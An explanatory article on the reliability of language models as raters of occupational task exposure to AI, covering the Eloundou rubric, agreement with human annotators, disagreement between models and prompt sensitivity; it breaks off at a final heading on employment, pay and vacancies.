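# How Reliably Language Models Rate the Capabilities and Effects of Language Models

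## What the ratings measure and how reliability is tested

A language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a system that developers train on large amounts of text. It can write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Economists, governments and AI companies want to know how much these models could change ordinary work, and many now ask the models themselves.

They do so mainly because there are so many tasks to rate. O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US government's database of occupations and the tasks each one involves. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. The list also changes. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release included new data from workers and occupational experts for 208 occupations. A researcher who wants to know which tasks AI could speed up needs almost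 19,000 judgements and, because AI changes faster than the list, needs them again when the next generation of systems arrives.

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical regression to extend the answers to the rest, according to a review of the field by the research group Epoch AI. A language model can instead rate every task directly. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) estimates that a model labels text at between 1/700 and 1/17,500 of the cost of a crowdworker on $15 an hour, and gets through tens of thousands of items in minutes. OpenAI supported the study, but the gap is so large that the model would still be much cheaper even if the estimate were quite optimistic. Even so, re-rating is not common. The best-known scores date from 2023, and *AI Exposure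 Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces a series of later policy studies that still build on them.

### Exposure, success and quality

A model may rate how much faster or better someone could do a job or a task, such as drafting contracts, with AI. Economists call this exposure. A high score does not mean that the worker will lose the job, or even that anyone has started to use AI for it.

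In another kind of rating, a model predicts whether it will succeed at a particular problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this by asking models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before they attempted them. A model may also grade finished work, such as a summary or an essay, and researchers call a model in that role a model judge.

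Reliability on one of these does not establish reliability on the others, because the rater has different information in each case. A model's forecast of whether it will solve a coding task can be checked by running its code. A model grading an essay can read the essay. A model rating exposure has only a task description from O\*NET, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons", and must imagine the workplace, the software and the time saved. No later event settles whether that rating was right.

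### The exposure rubric

Most exposure ratings derive from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Using its rubric, the written instructions for sorting tasks into levels, raters judge whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

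A task is E0 if the model cannot halve the time it takes without worse results. This includes manual work and work that needs a lot of face-to-face contact. A task is E1 if the model alone, in a chat window, can halve the time, as with translating a text or editing it to a specification. A task is E2 if the model alone cannot do this, but the rater can easily imagine added software that would make it possible, such as a tool that searches an organisation's own records. E3 covers tasks that depend on image capabilities, and Eloundou and colleagues merge it with E2 in their analysis.

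The boundaries between the labels are not clear-cut. One of the rubric's worked examples rates an allergist's prescribing as E2 because a human must still make the final decision, a reason that has little to do with missing software. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it partly because annotators could interpret it easily.

The rubric also specifies which AI system the rater should assume. In 2023 that was a text-only model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, rewrote the levels for a 2026 system that can use a browser and ordinary office software by itself. Under the 2023 wording, collecting current facts from the internet required extra software, which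 pointed to E2. A rater who assumes the 2026 system could reasonably choose E1. Since the task has not changed, a difference in scores between years can reflect progress in AI, a change in the rater, or both.

### From task labels to an occupation score

Eloundou and colleagues add up the labels in three ways, which they name with Greek letters. With E1 and E2 standing for the shares of an occupation's tasks at those levels:

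- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound that counts only what the model can do alone. Zeta is an upper bound that also counts what it could do if somebody built all the extra software. Beta, which most later work uses, gives half weight to what depends on software that still needs investment.

Take an invented occupation, a grants officer at a charity, with ten tasks.

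| Task | O\*NET type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Draft grant applications from programme notes | Core | E1 |
| Edit progress reports to a funder's format | Core | E1 |
| Find figures in the charity's past records | Core | E2 |
| Track deadlines across funders' systems | Supplemental | E2 |
| Reconcile grant spending with the accounts | Supplemental | E2 |
| Check new spending against long funding agreements | Supplemental | E2 |
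| Meet funders in person | Core | E0 |
| Visit funded projects | Core | E0 |
| Lead workshops with programme staff | Core | E0 |
| Set up displays at fundraising events | Supplemental | E0 |

Two tasks in ten are E1 and four are E2, so alpha is 0.20, beta is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40, and zeta is 0.60. A count of workers with at least half their tasks exposed would include the grants officer under zeta but not under alpha or beta.

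Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight in most of their occupation scores, which changes the figures again. O\*NET classes a task as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0, and as supplemental otherwise. The officer's six core and four supplemental tasks then have a total weight of 16, with 4 from E1 tasks and 5 from E2 tasks. Alpha rises to 0.25, beta barely changes, to 0.41, and zeta falls to 0.56.

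The half credit for E2 can change which occupations count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that no data can settle the right credit, since it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count as exposure today. With equal task weights, raising the credit to 0.75 would move the grants officer from 0.40 to 0.50, enough to count as exposed. Beta also doesn't show how much of a score comes from E1 and how much from E2. An occupation with four E1 tasks and six E0 tasks also scores 0.40, although its workers could have the whole benefit now, with no new software.

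### Reliability, validity and related terms

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same thing agree. Mouchel and colleagues tested it by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's answers, from 0 to 1. This changed the label on more than 20% of O\*NET tasks when the models had only the rubric, but on less than 1.6% when they also had news and research passages, details of the workplace and reasoning instructions.

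Validity is how closely ratings match the thing the researcher wants to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) take the distinction between reliability and validity from the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. A rater can have one without the other. They criticize research on model judges for mostly testing reliability. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a test of seven model judges on pairs of edited texts. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit didn't affect the relevant quality, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit did.

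Ranking is the order in which a rater places tasks or jobs, and level is the absolute score, or the share of jobs that counts as exposed. Suppose one model scores three jobs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The models rank the jobs identically but differ on level, since the first scores none of them above 0.5 and the second scores all of them above it.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the event happens. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives a medical example: when a well-calibrated model gives patients a 30% risk, 30% of them have the event. Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to cases that turn out positive than to those that do not. One common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so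 random guessing gives 0.5.

Ratings can discriminate well and still be very poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave 87 open mathematical conjectures an average 62% chance of being solved, and it solved nine, about 10%. Its AUROC was 0.714, so the scores would still have helped someone decide which conjectures to try first. *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction, likewise warns that risk estimates can be too high for every patient even when discrimination is good.

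Exposure scores have no direct counterpart to calibration in this sense. The grants officer's 0.40 is not a probability, so nobody can check it by seeing whether something happens 40% of the time. This makes errors in the level of exposure scores unusually hard to catch.

### Why averaging leaves shared bias in place

A natural response to an unreliable rater is to hire more raters and take the average. How much this helps depends on where the error comes from. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, who put the same job tasks to nine models, write each rating as a sum:

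rating = true exposure + bias shared by all raters + error particular to a rater + chance error

Chance error is the variation in a model's answers when it answers the same question again. Error particular to a rater might appear when one company's models score a task higher than their rivals do. Shared bias is error in the same direction across all models. Henseke and colleagues suggest one way this could happen, which is that the models have probably all trained on the same public discussion of AI and jobs and may repeat its beliefs instead of making an independent assessment.

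Suppose the true exposure of a task is 0.30, every model shares an upward bias of 0.10, and the remaining errors, rater-specific and random combined, have a standard deviation of 0.08. The average of nine independent raters will be near 0.40, with a standard error of 0.08 / √9, or about 0.027. The usual 95% interval, roughly 0.35 to 0.45, is narrow but excludes the true value.

Adding raters does not remove the bias they share. In this example, a single rater has a typical error (the root mean square) of about 0.13. Averaging nine raters reduces it to a little over 0.10, and averaging nine thousand would only reduce it to 0.10. The spread of the ratings does not reveal the bias either, because a panel with no shared bias would produce the same numbers for a task whose true exposure was 0.40.

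Even the standard error of 0.027 is optimistic, because it assumes that the raters' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A panel of k raters whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent raters. For Kohli's panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The correlation may be different for exposure ratings, but if it were the same, the standard error in the example would double to about 0.054.

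A uniform shared bias, such as every task scoring 0.10 too high, makes the scores wrong but doesn't change their order. The order can change if the bias is larger for activities that people often discuss in connection with AI. For example, a task with true exposure of 0.30 and a bias of 0.10 scores 0.40, ahead of a task with true exposure of 0.35 and a bias of 0.02, which scores 0.37.

### Standards of truth

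Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the panel. Researchers can compare the ratings with four main standards, each of which misses some errors.

Human labels can be wrong about jobs that the annotators have never done. Eloundou and colleagues used annotators who knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and advised against treating any of their sets of labels as the "definitive ground truth". Worker reports can miss AI built into familiar software, such as a grammar checker, because workers may not notice it. Observed use usually comes from the logs of one company's assistant, so it misses work that people do with other products. It also misses tasks that AI could speed up but that nobody has yet tried using it for. Measured performance can miss partial help. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues discuss, tests whether AI agents can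 complete real remote-work projects to an acceptable standard, but an agent that fails a project might still have saved a worker half the time.

A standard is most useful when its errors have different causes from the models' errors. Henseke and colleagues point out that public talk about AI could lead models to overrate a task and also lead workers to describe the software they use for it as AI. The models' ratings and workers' reports would then agree for a reason unrelated to what the technology can do. Partly for this reason, they also compared their scores with pay and job adverts, which reflect employers' decisions rather than beliefs about AI.

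## Agreement with human annotators on the same tasks

The practice of having a language model rate exposure goes back to a paper by Eloundou and colleagues, first released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. They collected labels from people and from GPT-4 and reported how often the two matched. They based their main results on the human labels, but presented GPT-4's as a demonstration that a model could produce such ratings efficiently and at scale.

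### How people and GPT-4 labelled the tasks

The human annotators rated only a subset of the O\*NET tasks directly. They also rated all 2,087 of the database's "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions; most tasks are linked to one or more of them. The authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity, and contractors labelled the rest. The contractors had previously reviewed the outputs of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI's alignment work, in which human feedback helps to train the models. They knew the technology well but did not work in the occupations they were rating. A model trained on such feedback may also have picked up some of its reviewers' assumptions, which would make it more likely to agree with them.

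An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 pairs of task and occupation, so it often had more information than the human annotators. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both gambling cage workers, who cash cheques in person, and online merchants, who email confirmations to customers. A person labelling that activity gave a single answer, usually without knowing which occupations it belonged to, while GPT-4 rated each job's version separately. Some disagreements could therefore arise even if people and GPT-4 had the same view of AI. This was probably not the main cause, because agreement stayed about the same under several methods of turning activity labels into task labels, including one that picked a matching label wherever one existed.

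They also compared GPT-4's answers with a small set of their own labels and reworded its rubric to improve agreement, so people and GPT-4 worked from slightly different texts. This is a reasonable way to convey a rubric's meaning to a model, but it means that the agreement is not an independent test. For an independent test, they would have had to finalize the prompt first and then compare GPT-4's answers with labels from people who had played no part in the tuning.

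Finally, they collected extra labels for pairs with significant disagreement. Rechecking only disputed cases can also raise agreement, because nobody rechecks the cases where both sides made the same mistake. If anything, the published figures should overstate GPT-4's agreement with human annotators.

### What the agreement figures mean

The table gives the published agreement and correlation for each exposure measure, along with kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, calculated using the published shares of tasks at each level. The last two columns compare GPT-4's ratings with those it gave under a reworded rubric.

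| Measure | Agreement with people | Correlation with people | Kappa with people | Agreement with itself | Correlation with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (E1 only) | 80.8% | 0.223 | 0.23 | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| Beta (E1 + half of E2) | 65.6% | 0.591 | 0.44 | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| Zeta (E1 + E2) | 82.1% | 0.654 | 0.64 | 82.4% | 0.680 |

The 80.8% agreement on alpha is weak evidence that GPT-4 labels tasks as people do, because random labeling at the same rates would produce about 75% agreement. Alpha depends only on whether a task is E1, and people gave that label to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both choose E1 for 0.15 × 0.14, or 2.1%, of tasks and both reject it for 0.85 × 0.86, or 73.1%.

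Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For alpha this is (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation is almost the same, at 0.223, as expected when two raters giving yes-or-no labels say yes about equally often.

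In the same figures, people and GPT-4 both labelled roughly 15% of tasks as directly exposed (E1), meaning that a chat window alone could speed them up, but they mostly disagreed about which tasks these were. Out of every 1,000 tasks, people labelled 150 as E1 and GPT-4 labelled 140, but only about 49 received the label from both. GPT-4 therefore missed about two thirds of the tasks that people chose, and chose about 90 others.

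On zeta, people counted 47% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 counted 56%, so chance agreement is only about 50%, and the observed 82.1% gives a kappa of 0.64. People and GPT-4 largely agreed on whether AI could help with a task once somebody had built the right software, but disagreed much more on whether that software was necessary. When they differed on zeta, GPT-4 called the task exposed in about three cases out of four. Eloundou and colleagues write in their abstract that between 47 and 56% of tasks could be done much faster with added software. The ends of that range are the human and GPT-4 figures.

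In the rewording test on zeta, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as often as it agreed with itself under different wording, so there was little room for a better match. On alpha, it agreed with itself far more (0.611) than with the annotators (0.223), so unstable answers cannot explain most of the gap. GPT-4 seems to have distinguished E1 from E2 differently from the annotators, and fairly consistently. However, one rewording is a mild test, and newer models given the original rubric differ considerably from one another.

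Ratings from people and GPT-4 agree more closely when averaged over whole occupations than on single tasks, because some of the disagreements cancel out. The mean alpha of an occupation was 0.14 for both, the mean beta was 0.30 from people and 0.34 from GPT-4, and the mean zeta was 0.46 from people and 0.55 from GPT-4. GPT-4's beta scores were higher than people's on average but lower for the most exposed occupations.

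Eloundou and colleagues did not study the causes of disagreement rigorously, but they noticed three kinds of task on which people and the model tended to get stuck:

- Tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits.
- Tasks such as counselling and making decisions, where a rule or norm calls for human judgement or empathy.
- Tasks such as making reservations, which existing technology can already automate.

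These disagreements are about how to apply the rubric, not about what a language model can do. The rubric does not make clear whether raters should count social obstacles, or what they should do when older software has already saved the time. Clearer instructions might remove such disagreements, but better models would not.

The researchers also had doubts about the tasks. A list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that a job requires, and some tasks can't be done until others are finished. When tasks were not weighted by importance, the method produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Human and model ratings would share these faults because both start from the same list, so agreement between them cannot reveal the problem.

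### Later comparisons with experts

The best result for models so far comes from the UK Civil Service. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from job adverts and had eight models estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of each task current AI systems could perform. Fifteen reviewers who specialise in developing and evaluating AI tools for civil service work scored 71 of these tasks, from ten roles, using the same rubric. The models' average scores correlated at 0.894 with the reviewers' average scores. The researchers had designed the prompt by measuring how much each part of it changed the scores rather than by tuning it to human labels, which makes this a cleaner test than the one in 2023.

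Even a perfect model would not correlate at 1 with the reviewers' average, because that average contains errors. To see how high a score was realistic, Ledingham and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into panels of eight and seven 500 times. The eight reviewers' average correlated at 0.89 with the other seven's, and the models' average correlated at 0.87 with that of the same seven. On these tasks, replacing a panel of eight experts with a panel of eight models would have reduced agreement with the other reviewers very little.

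Replacing a single expert with a model would have done even less harm, since the reviewers disagreed a good deal among themselves. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.361. (This measures agreement among any number of raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and is unrelated to the exposure measure of the same name.) The average reviewer correlated with the panel's mean at only 0.664, while the eight models ranged from 0.676 to 0.874. Anyone who had checked a model against just one reviewer would probably have found a much weaker match and might have blamed the model for the reviewer's inconsistency.

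People sometimes label work more consistently than this. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) asked three annotators to sort 150 small steps of work by the type of intelligence each step needs, such as language or physical skill, and the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.90. That question is about the step itself, whereas an exposure rating also depends on guesses about the technology and the workplace.

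The models rated civil service tasks slightly lower than the human reviewers did. Their average was 0.039 below the human mean overall and lower in eight of the ten roles, and the gap was larger for tasks with higher scores. The typical difference on a task was 0.081, less than one 0.1-point step on the scale. These differences are small, but 71 tasks from one employer are a limited basis for generalising, and the reviewers were AI specialists, not the clerks and caseworkers whose jobs they were scoring.

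In agriculture the error was much larger and in the opposite direction. Benos, Marinoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Evaluating Workforce Risk of Robotization*, asked ChatGPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini 2.0 Flash how far robots could take over the tasks of 15 farming occupations. They repeated the exercise on ten consecutive days in February 2025 and averaged the answers. They compared these averages with scores from an earlier study, whose expert assessors had also interviewed people working in these jobs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores were on average 0.229 higher than the experts'.

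| Occupation | Experts | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Soil and plant scientists | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Farm and home management educators | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Agricultural technicians | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Agricultural equipment operators | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Crop, nursery and greenhouse workers | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Graders and sorters of produce | 0.92 | 0.88 |

In these six of the 15 occupations, the models gave much higher scores than the experts to jobs the experts considered safe and slightly lower scores to some the experts considered easy to automate, so the difference was not constant. The experts placed eight occupations in the lowest third of the scale, while the models' average scores placed none there. The models agreed with the experts more closely on the ranking of occupations than on the scores themselves. The published scores for all 15 occupations imply a correlation of about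 0.78 between the experts and the average of the models.

Benos and colleagues attribute the overestimates mainly to the models' reliance on grey literature (reports and other material outside academic journals) and on idealised technological scenarios, and to their limited understanding of how complicated farm work is. All three models are now old, and the question was about robots, not language models, so the study is weak evidence of how far a current model would overrate exposure to AI. It is better evidence that a model's ratings can correlate fairly well with human ratings and still be much too high.

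A third comparison shows that a correlation can mislead. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a Gemini model rate 18,797 O\*NET tasks for automation of every kind, including robots and ordinary software, under the conditions of 124 countries. They collected no new human labels but compared their ratings with both 2023 sets. The correlation was 0.542 with GPT-4's ratings across 18,739 tasks and 0.752 with human ratings across 98 tasks.

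The newer model's higher correlation with people than with GPT-4 may not mean that it is closer to people, because the two figures come from very different sets of tasks and a correlation depends on the mix of cases. If many of the 98 tasks are obviously exposed or obviously not, almost any competent rater would do well on them. A fair comparison would need the correlation with GPT-4 on the same 98 tasks. Across 923 occupations, where both sets of scores are available, the newer model correlates slightly more with GPT-4's scores (0.406) than with the human ones (0.387).

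Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the definition of exposure. The correlation between Garg and colleagues' ratings for the United States and GPT-4's occupation scores was 0.22 when the ratings counted automation of all kinds. It was 0.78 when they counted only automation that works by transforming information or drawing inferences, which is closer to what language models do. The scales are too different to tell which set of ratings is too high.

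The models do not err in a consistent direction across these studies. GPT-4 matched people's average on alpha and exceeded it by nine percentage points on zeta, the eight civil service models gave slightly low ratings, and the three farming models gave ratings that were far too high. A researcher therefore cannot apply a correction from one study to another.

### Models as annotators in other fields

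Social scientists had begun testing models as annotators at about the same time. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli had ChatGPT and crowd workers sort tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. Measured against trained annotators' labels, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than the crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result applies only partly to exposure ratings, because an annotator can find a tweet's topic in its text, while a task's exposure also depends on what models can do.

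Later work shifted from the accuracy of labels to the conclusions researchers draw from them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models of the time, about a third of the hypotheses led to incorrect conclusions, and with small models about half did. More accurate models led to fewer errors, but high accuracy did not remove the risk. They use "LLM hacking" to mean errors caused by a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentional or not. With a few models and a few reworded prompts, they could make almost any result look statistically significant.

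Accurate labels can support false findings when the errors differ between groups. Suppose 40% of clerical tasks and 40% of technical tasks are truly exposed, and a model labels 90% of the tasks in each group correctly. All its errors in the clerical group are unexposed tasks labeled as exposed, and all its errors in the technical group are exposed tasks labeled as unexposed. The model would then label 50% of clerical tasks and 30% of technical tasks as exposed. A study based on these labels would find a gap of 20 percentage points where none exists.

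Exposure ratings are sensitive to the same choices. Ledingham and colleagues tested eleven versions of a prompt on 5,623 tasks with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they removed the numeric bands that divided up the scale, scores fell by 13% on average, and the distribution shifted 27 times as much as when they reran the original prompt. Removing the instruction to reason before scoring shifted it 12 times as much. Other changes, such as giving the model a persona or dropping the descriptions of the bands, made almost no difference. Garg and colleagues compared three versions of their prompt that had the same rules and differed only in wording and order. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, 11 to 16% switched between exposed and unexposed.

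These shifts matter because researchers usually go on to relate exposure to other variables. Ledingham and colleagues, for instance, found that civil service jobs with higher exposure had fewer vacancies after the release of ChatGPT. In the second year, postings were 10.4% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. If the models had overrated clerical work while departments were cutting clerical posts for unrelated reasons, the overrating could have produced such a result. The result held after the researchers controlled for administrative grades. The correlation of 0.894 between the models' ratings and the reviewers' could not have ruled the problem out, because it does not show whether the remaining errors are concentrated in particular kinds of job. A sample of human labels can help correct such estimates, but it has to be large enough to show how the errors differ between groups.

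### Human labels as a standard

Close agreement with annotators is good evidence that a model applies a rubric as those people would. This is useful for extending a panel's judgement to millions of tasks it has no time to read, as in the civil service study. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that the scores are right. In the GPT-4 and civil service comparisons, the annotators' expertise was in AI, and they may misjudge an unfamiliar job for the same reasons as a model that has learned about it only from text. Workers know the job better, though they may know less about the technology.

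Experts in a given period may also share a view of what machines are good at. Gao and Huang grouped small steps of work into classes and compared how exposed each class appears on measures from different years. In Frey and Osborne's expert-based estimates from 2013, physical work with tools had the highest average probability of automation (0.70) and planning and design had the lowest (0.29). On Gao and Huang's 2026 index, which relies on language models, physical work with tools scores 0.06 and planning and design scores 0.50.

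They acknowledge that part of this reversal reflects a difference in scope, because the 2013 estimates covered robots as well as software, but they argue that the choice of scope itself depends on what people at the time expected machines to do. A model that reproduced the 2013 estimates perfectly would have rated planning and design as the work least open to automation.

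## Disagreement between models given the same tasks

Most exposure studies use a single model as the rater, so their results may depend on which model they use. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three models rate identical tasks using the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%.

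*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that agreement on task labels among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 ranged from 57 to 73%, and that mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. In 2023, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on about 66% of beta scores, so the newer models agree with one another roughly as often as GPT-4 agreed with people.

Accounts of the study differ on what the 14% to 51% range measures. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The paper's abstract, however, reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, and 0.51 is 3.6 times 0.14, so the figures are means. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, likewise gives 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks. It gives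 a separate range for the share of occupations at high risk, from 3% under one model to 51% under another. Both ranges end at 51%, which may explain the confusion.

The word "direct" suggests that the means are alphas, which count only E1 tasks. GPT-4's alpha in the original study also averaged 0.14, and both articles include GPT-4 as a fourth model. If so, the models differed a great deal over whether a task needs extra software or only a chat window. GPT-4 and the human annotators had also disagreed about this.

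The models disagreed mostly about office jobs. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, and the models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4's original scores rated economists as 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated them just over 50% and Claude 80%.

### Different labels, similar order

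Yin also told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate". But a later paper, Ogut and Yin's *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), found correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 for every pair among GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, which all scored 682 occupations under the Eloundou rubric. Yin's remark and the paper may refer to different scores, such as alpha in one and beta in the other. Still, the published correlations are better evidence than a remark in an interview, and they show that the models substantially agree on how to rank the occupations.

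Two models can often disagree on labels and still largely agree on how the tasks rank. For example, model A might label every task that AI can help with as E1, while model B labels the same tasks as E2.

| Occupation (ten tasks each) | Labels from A | Labels from B | Beta from A | Beta from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 8 E1, 2 E0 | 8 E2, 2 E0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Shop manager | 4 E1, 6 E0 | 4 E2, 6 E0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
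| Plumber | 1 E1, 9 E0 | 1 E2, 9 E0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Models A and B give the same label to only 17 of the 30 tasks (57%), and A's mean score is twice B's, but their occupation scores correlate perfectly. Disagreements between real models are less regular, but averaging by occupation still cancels out many of them, as it did for GPT-4 and the human annotators.

### Nine models and 1,100 ratings

Henseke and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on order and level. They paired 44 work activities from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, such as reading long documents or carrying heavy objects, with each of 25 occupation groups. This gave 1,100 "cells", for example selling in a skilled trade. Five GPT models, three Gemini models and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 rated every cell. The models used a modified rubric that counts a time saving of 25% instead of 50% and asks for a probability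 for each exposure level instead of a single label. The researchers then scored each worker's job, weighting each activity by how important the worker had rated it.

The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.81 means that two models order a random pair of cells the same way about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

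The levels differed much more. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across models, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The second range is wider because a cut-off magnifies differences in the mean. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, close to the spread in this study, a mean of 0.29 puts about 2% of jobs above 0.5, and a mean of 0.46 puts about 34% there. The number of "highly exposed" jobs is therefore among the least reliable figures to take from a single model's ratings.

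Newer models do not consistently give higher scores, as one would expect if knowing about more recent progress in AI raised their ratings. Among Google's models, mean exposure fell from 0.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35 for the most recent model. This supports a warning from Yin, Vu and Persico, quoted by Northwestern University, that researchers cannot update an index by rerunning an old rubric with a new model, because changing the rater introduces its own bias.

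The order is also more reliable for some comparisons than for others. Under every model, high-skilled occupations ranked at least 31 percentile points above low-skilled ones on average. All nine models placed elementary construction, storage and process plant occupations among the lowest eight of 78. At the top, however, media professionals ranged from 1st to 15th, partly because the survey included only 34 of them. Two models reversed the order of the two most skilled groups, although by less than a percentile point. The ratings can separate office work from manual work with some confidence, but they are less reliable for judging which of two office jobs, such as accountant and advertising manager, is more exposed.

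### What changes a rating

Henseke and colleagues also varied one part of the rating process at a time to measure how much each part affects the ratings. The table shows how similarly the resulting ratings rank the 1,100 cells, where 1 means the order is identical. These scores don't change if one set of ratings is higher than another by a constant amount.

| What varies | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Ratings averaged |
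|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |
| Company | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |

The random seed determines the chance choices a model makes as it writes an answer. Rerunning the same prompt with a new seed is the easiest check, but it misses most of the unreliability. Removing the randomness doesn't help much either. With its temperature set to zero, GPT-4o produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 on average with the rankings from five ordinary runs, which correlated at 0.90 with one another.

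The order changed about as much between versions of Gemini as between models from different companies. Comparing only the latest model from each company would miss the differences between generations. The prompt result comes from a single model, so other models may be more or less sensitive to wording.

Differences between raters made up a quarter of the variation in scores. Of that quarter, 11% came from the company's general style, 17% from the model version, and 72% from particular combinations of model and cell. A simple correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from every GPT-5.1 score, could therefore remove at most 28% of the disagreement. Averaging the models' scores removes more, because much of the other 72% cancels out. The study's estimate of reliability rises from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of all nine.

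Raising the time-saving threshold from 25% to 50% lowered the scores substantially but changed their ranking little. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.90 across cells and 0.91 across workers. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), which uses two Claude models to score occupations, reports that four versions of the prompt also gave different absolute scores but preserved the ranking.

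A bigger change to the question did change the ranking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the original Eloundou rubric, which asks for one label per task, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with its ranking under the new rubric. No two models in the panel differed that much when they answered the same question. Part of the drop comes from the many ties created by the original rubric, which allows only three scores. Mean exposure also rose to 0.54, above all nine models' means, even though the original threshold is stricter, possibly because a single label cannot show that only part of a broad activity, such as solving problems, is exposed.

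### From ratings to employment, pay and vacancies

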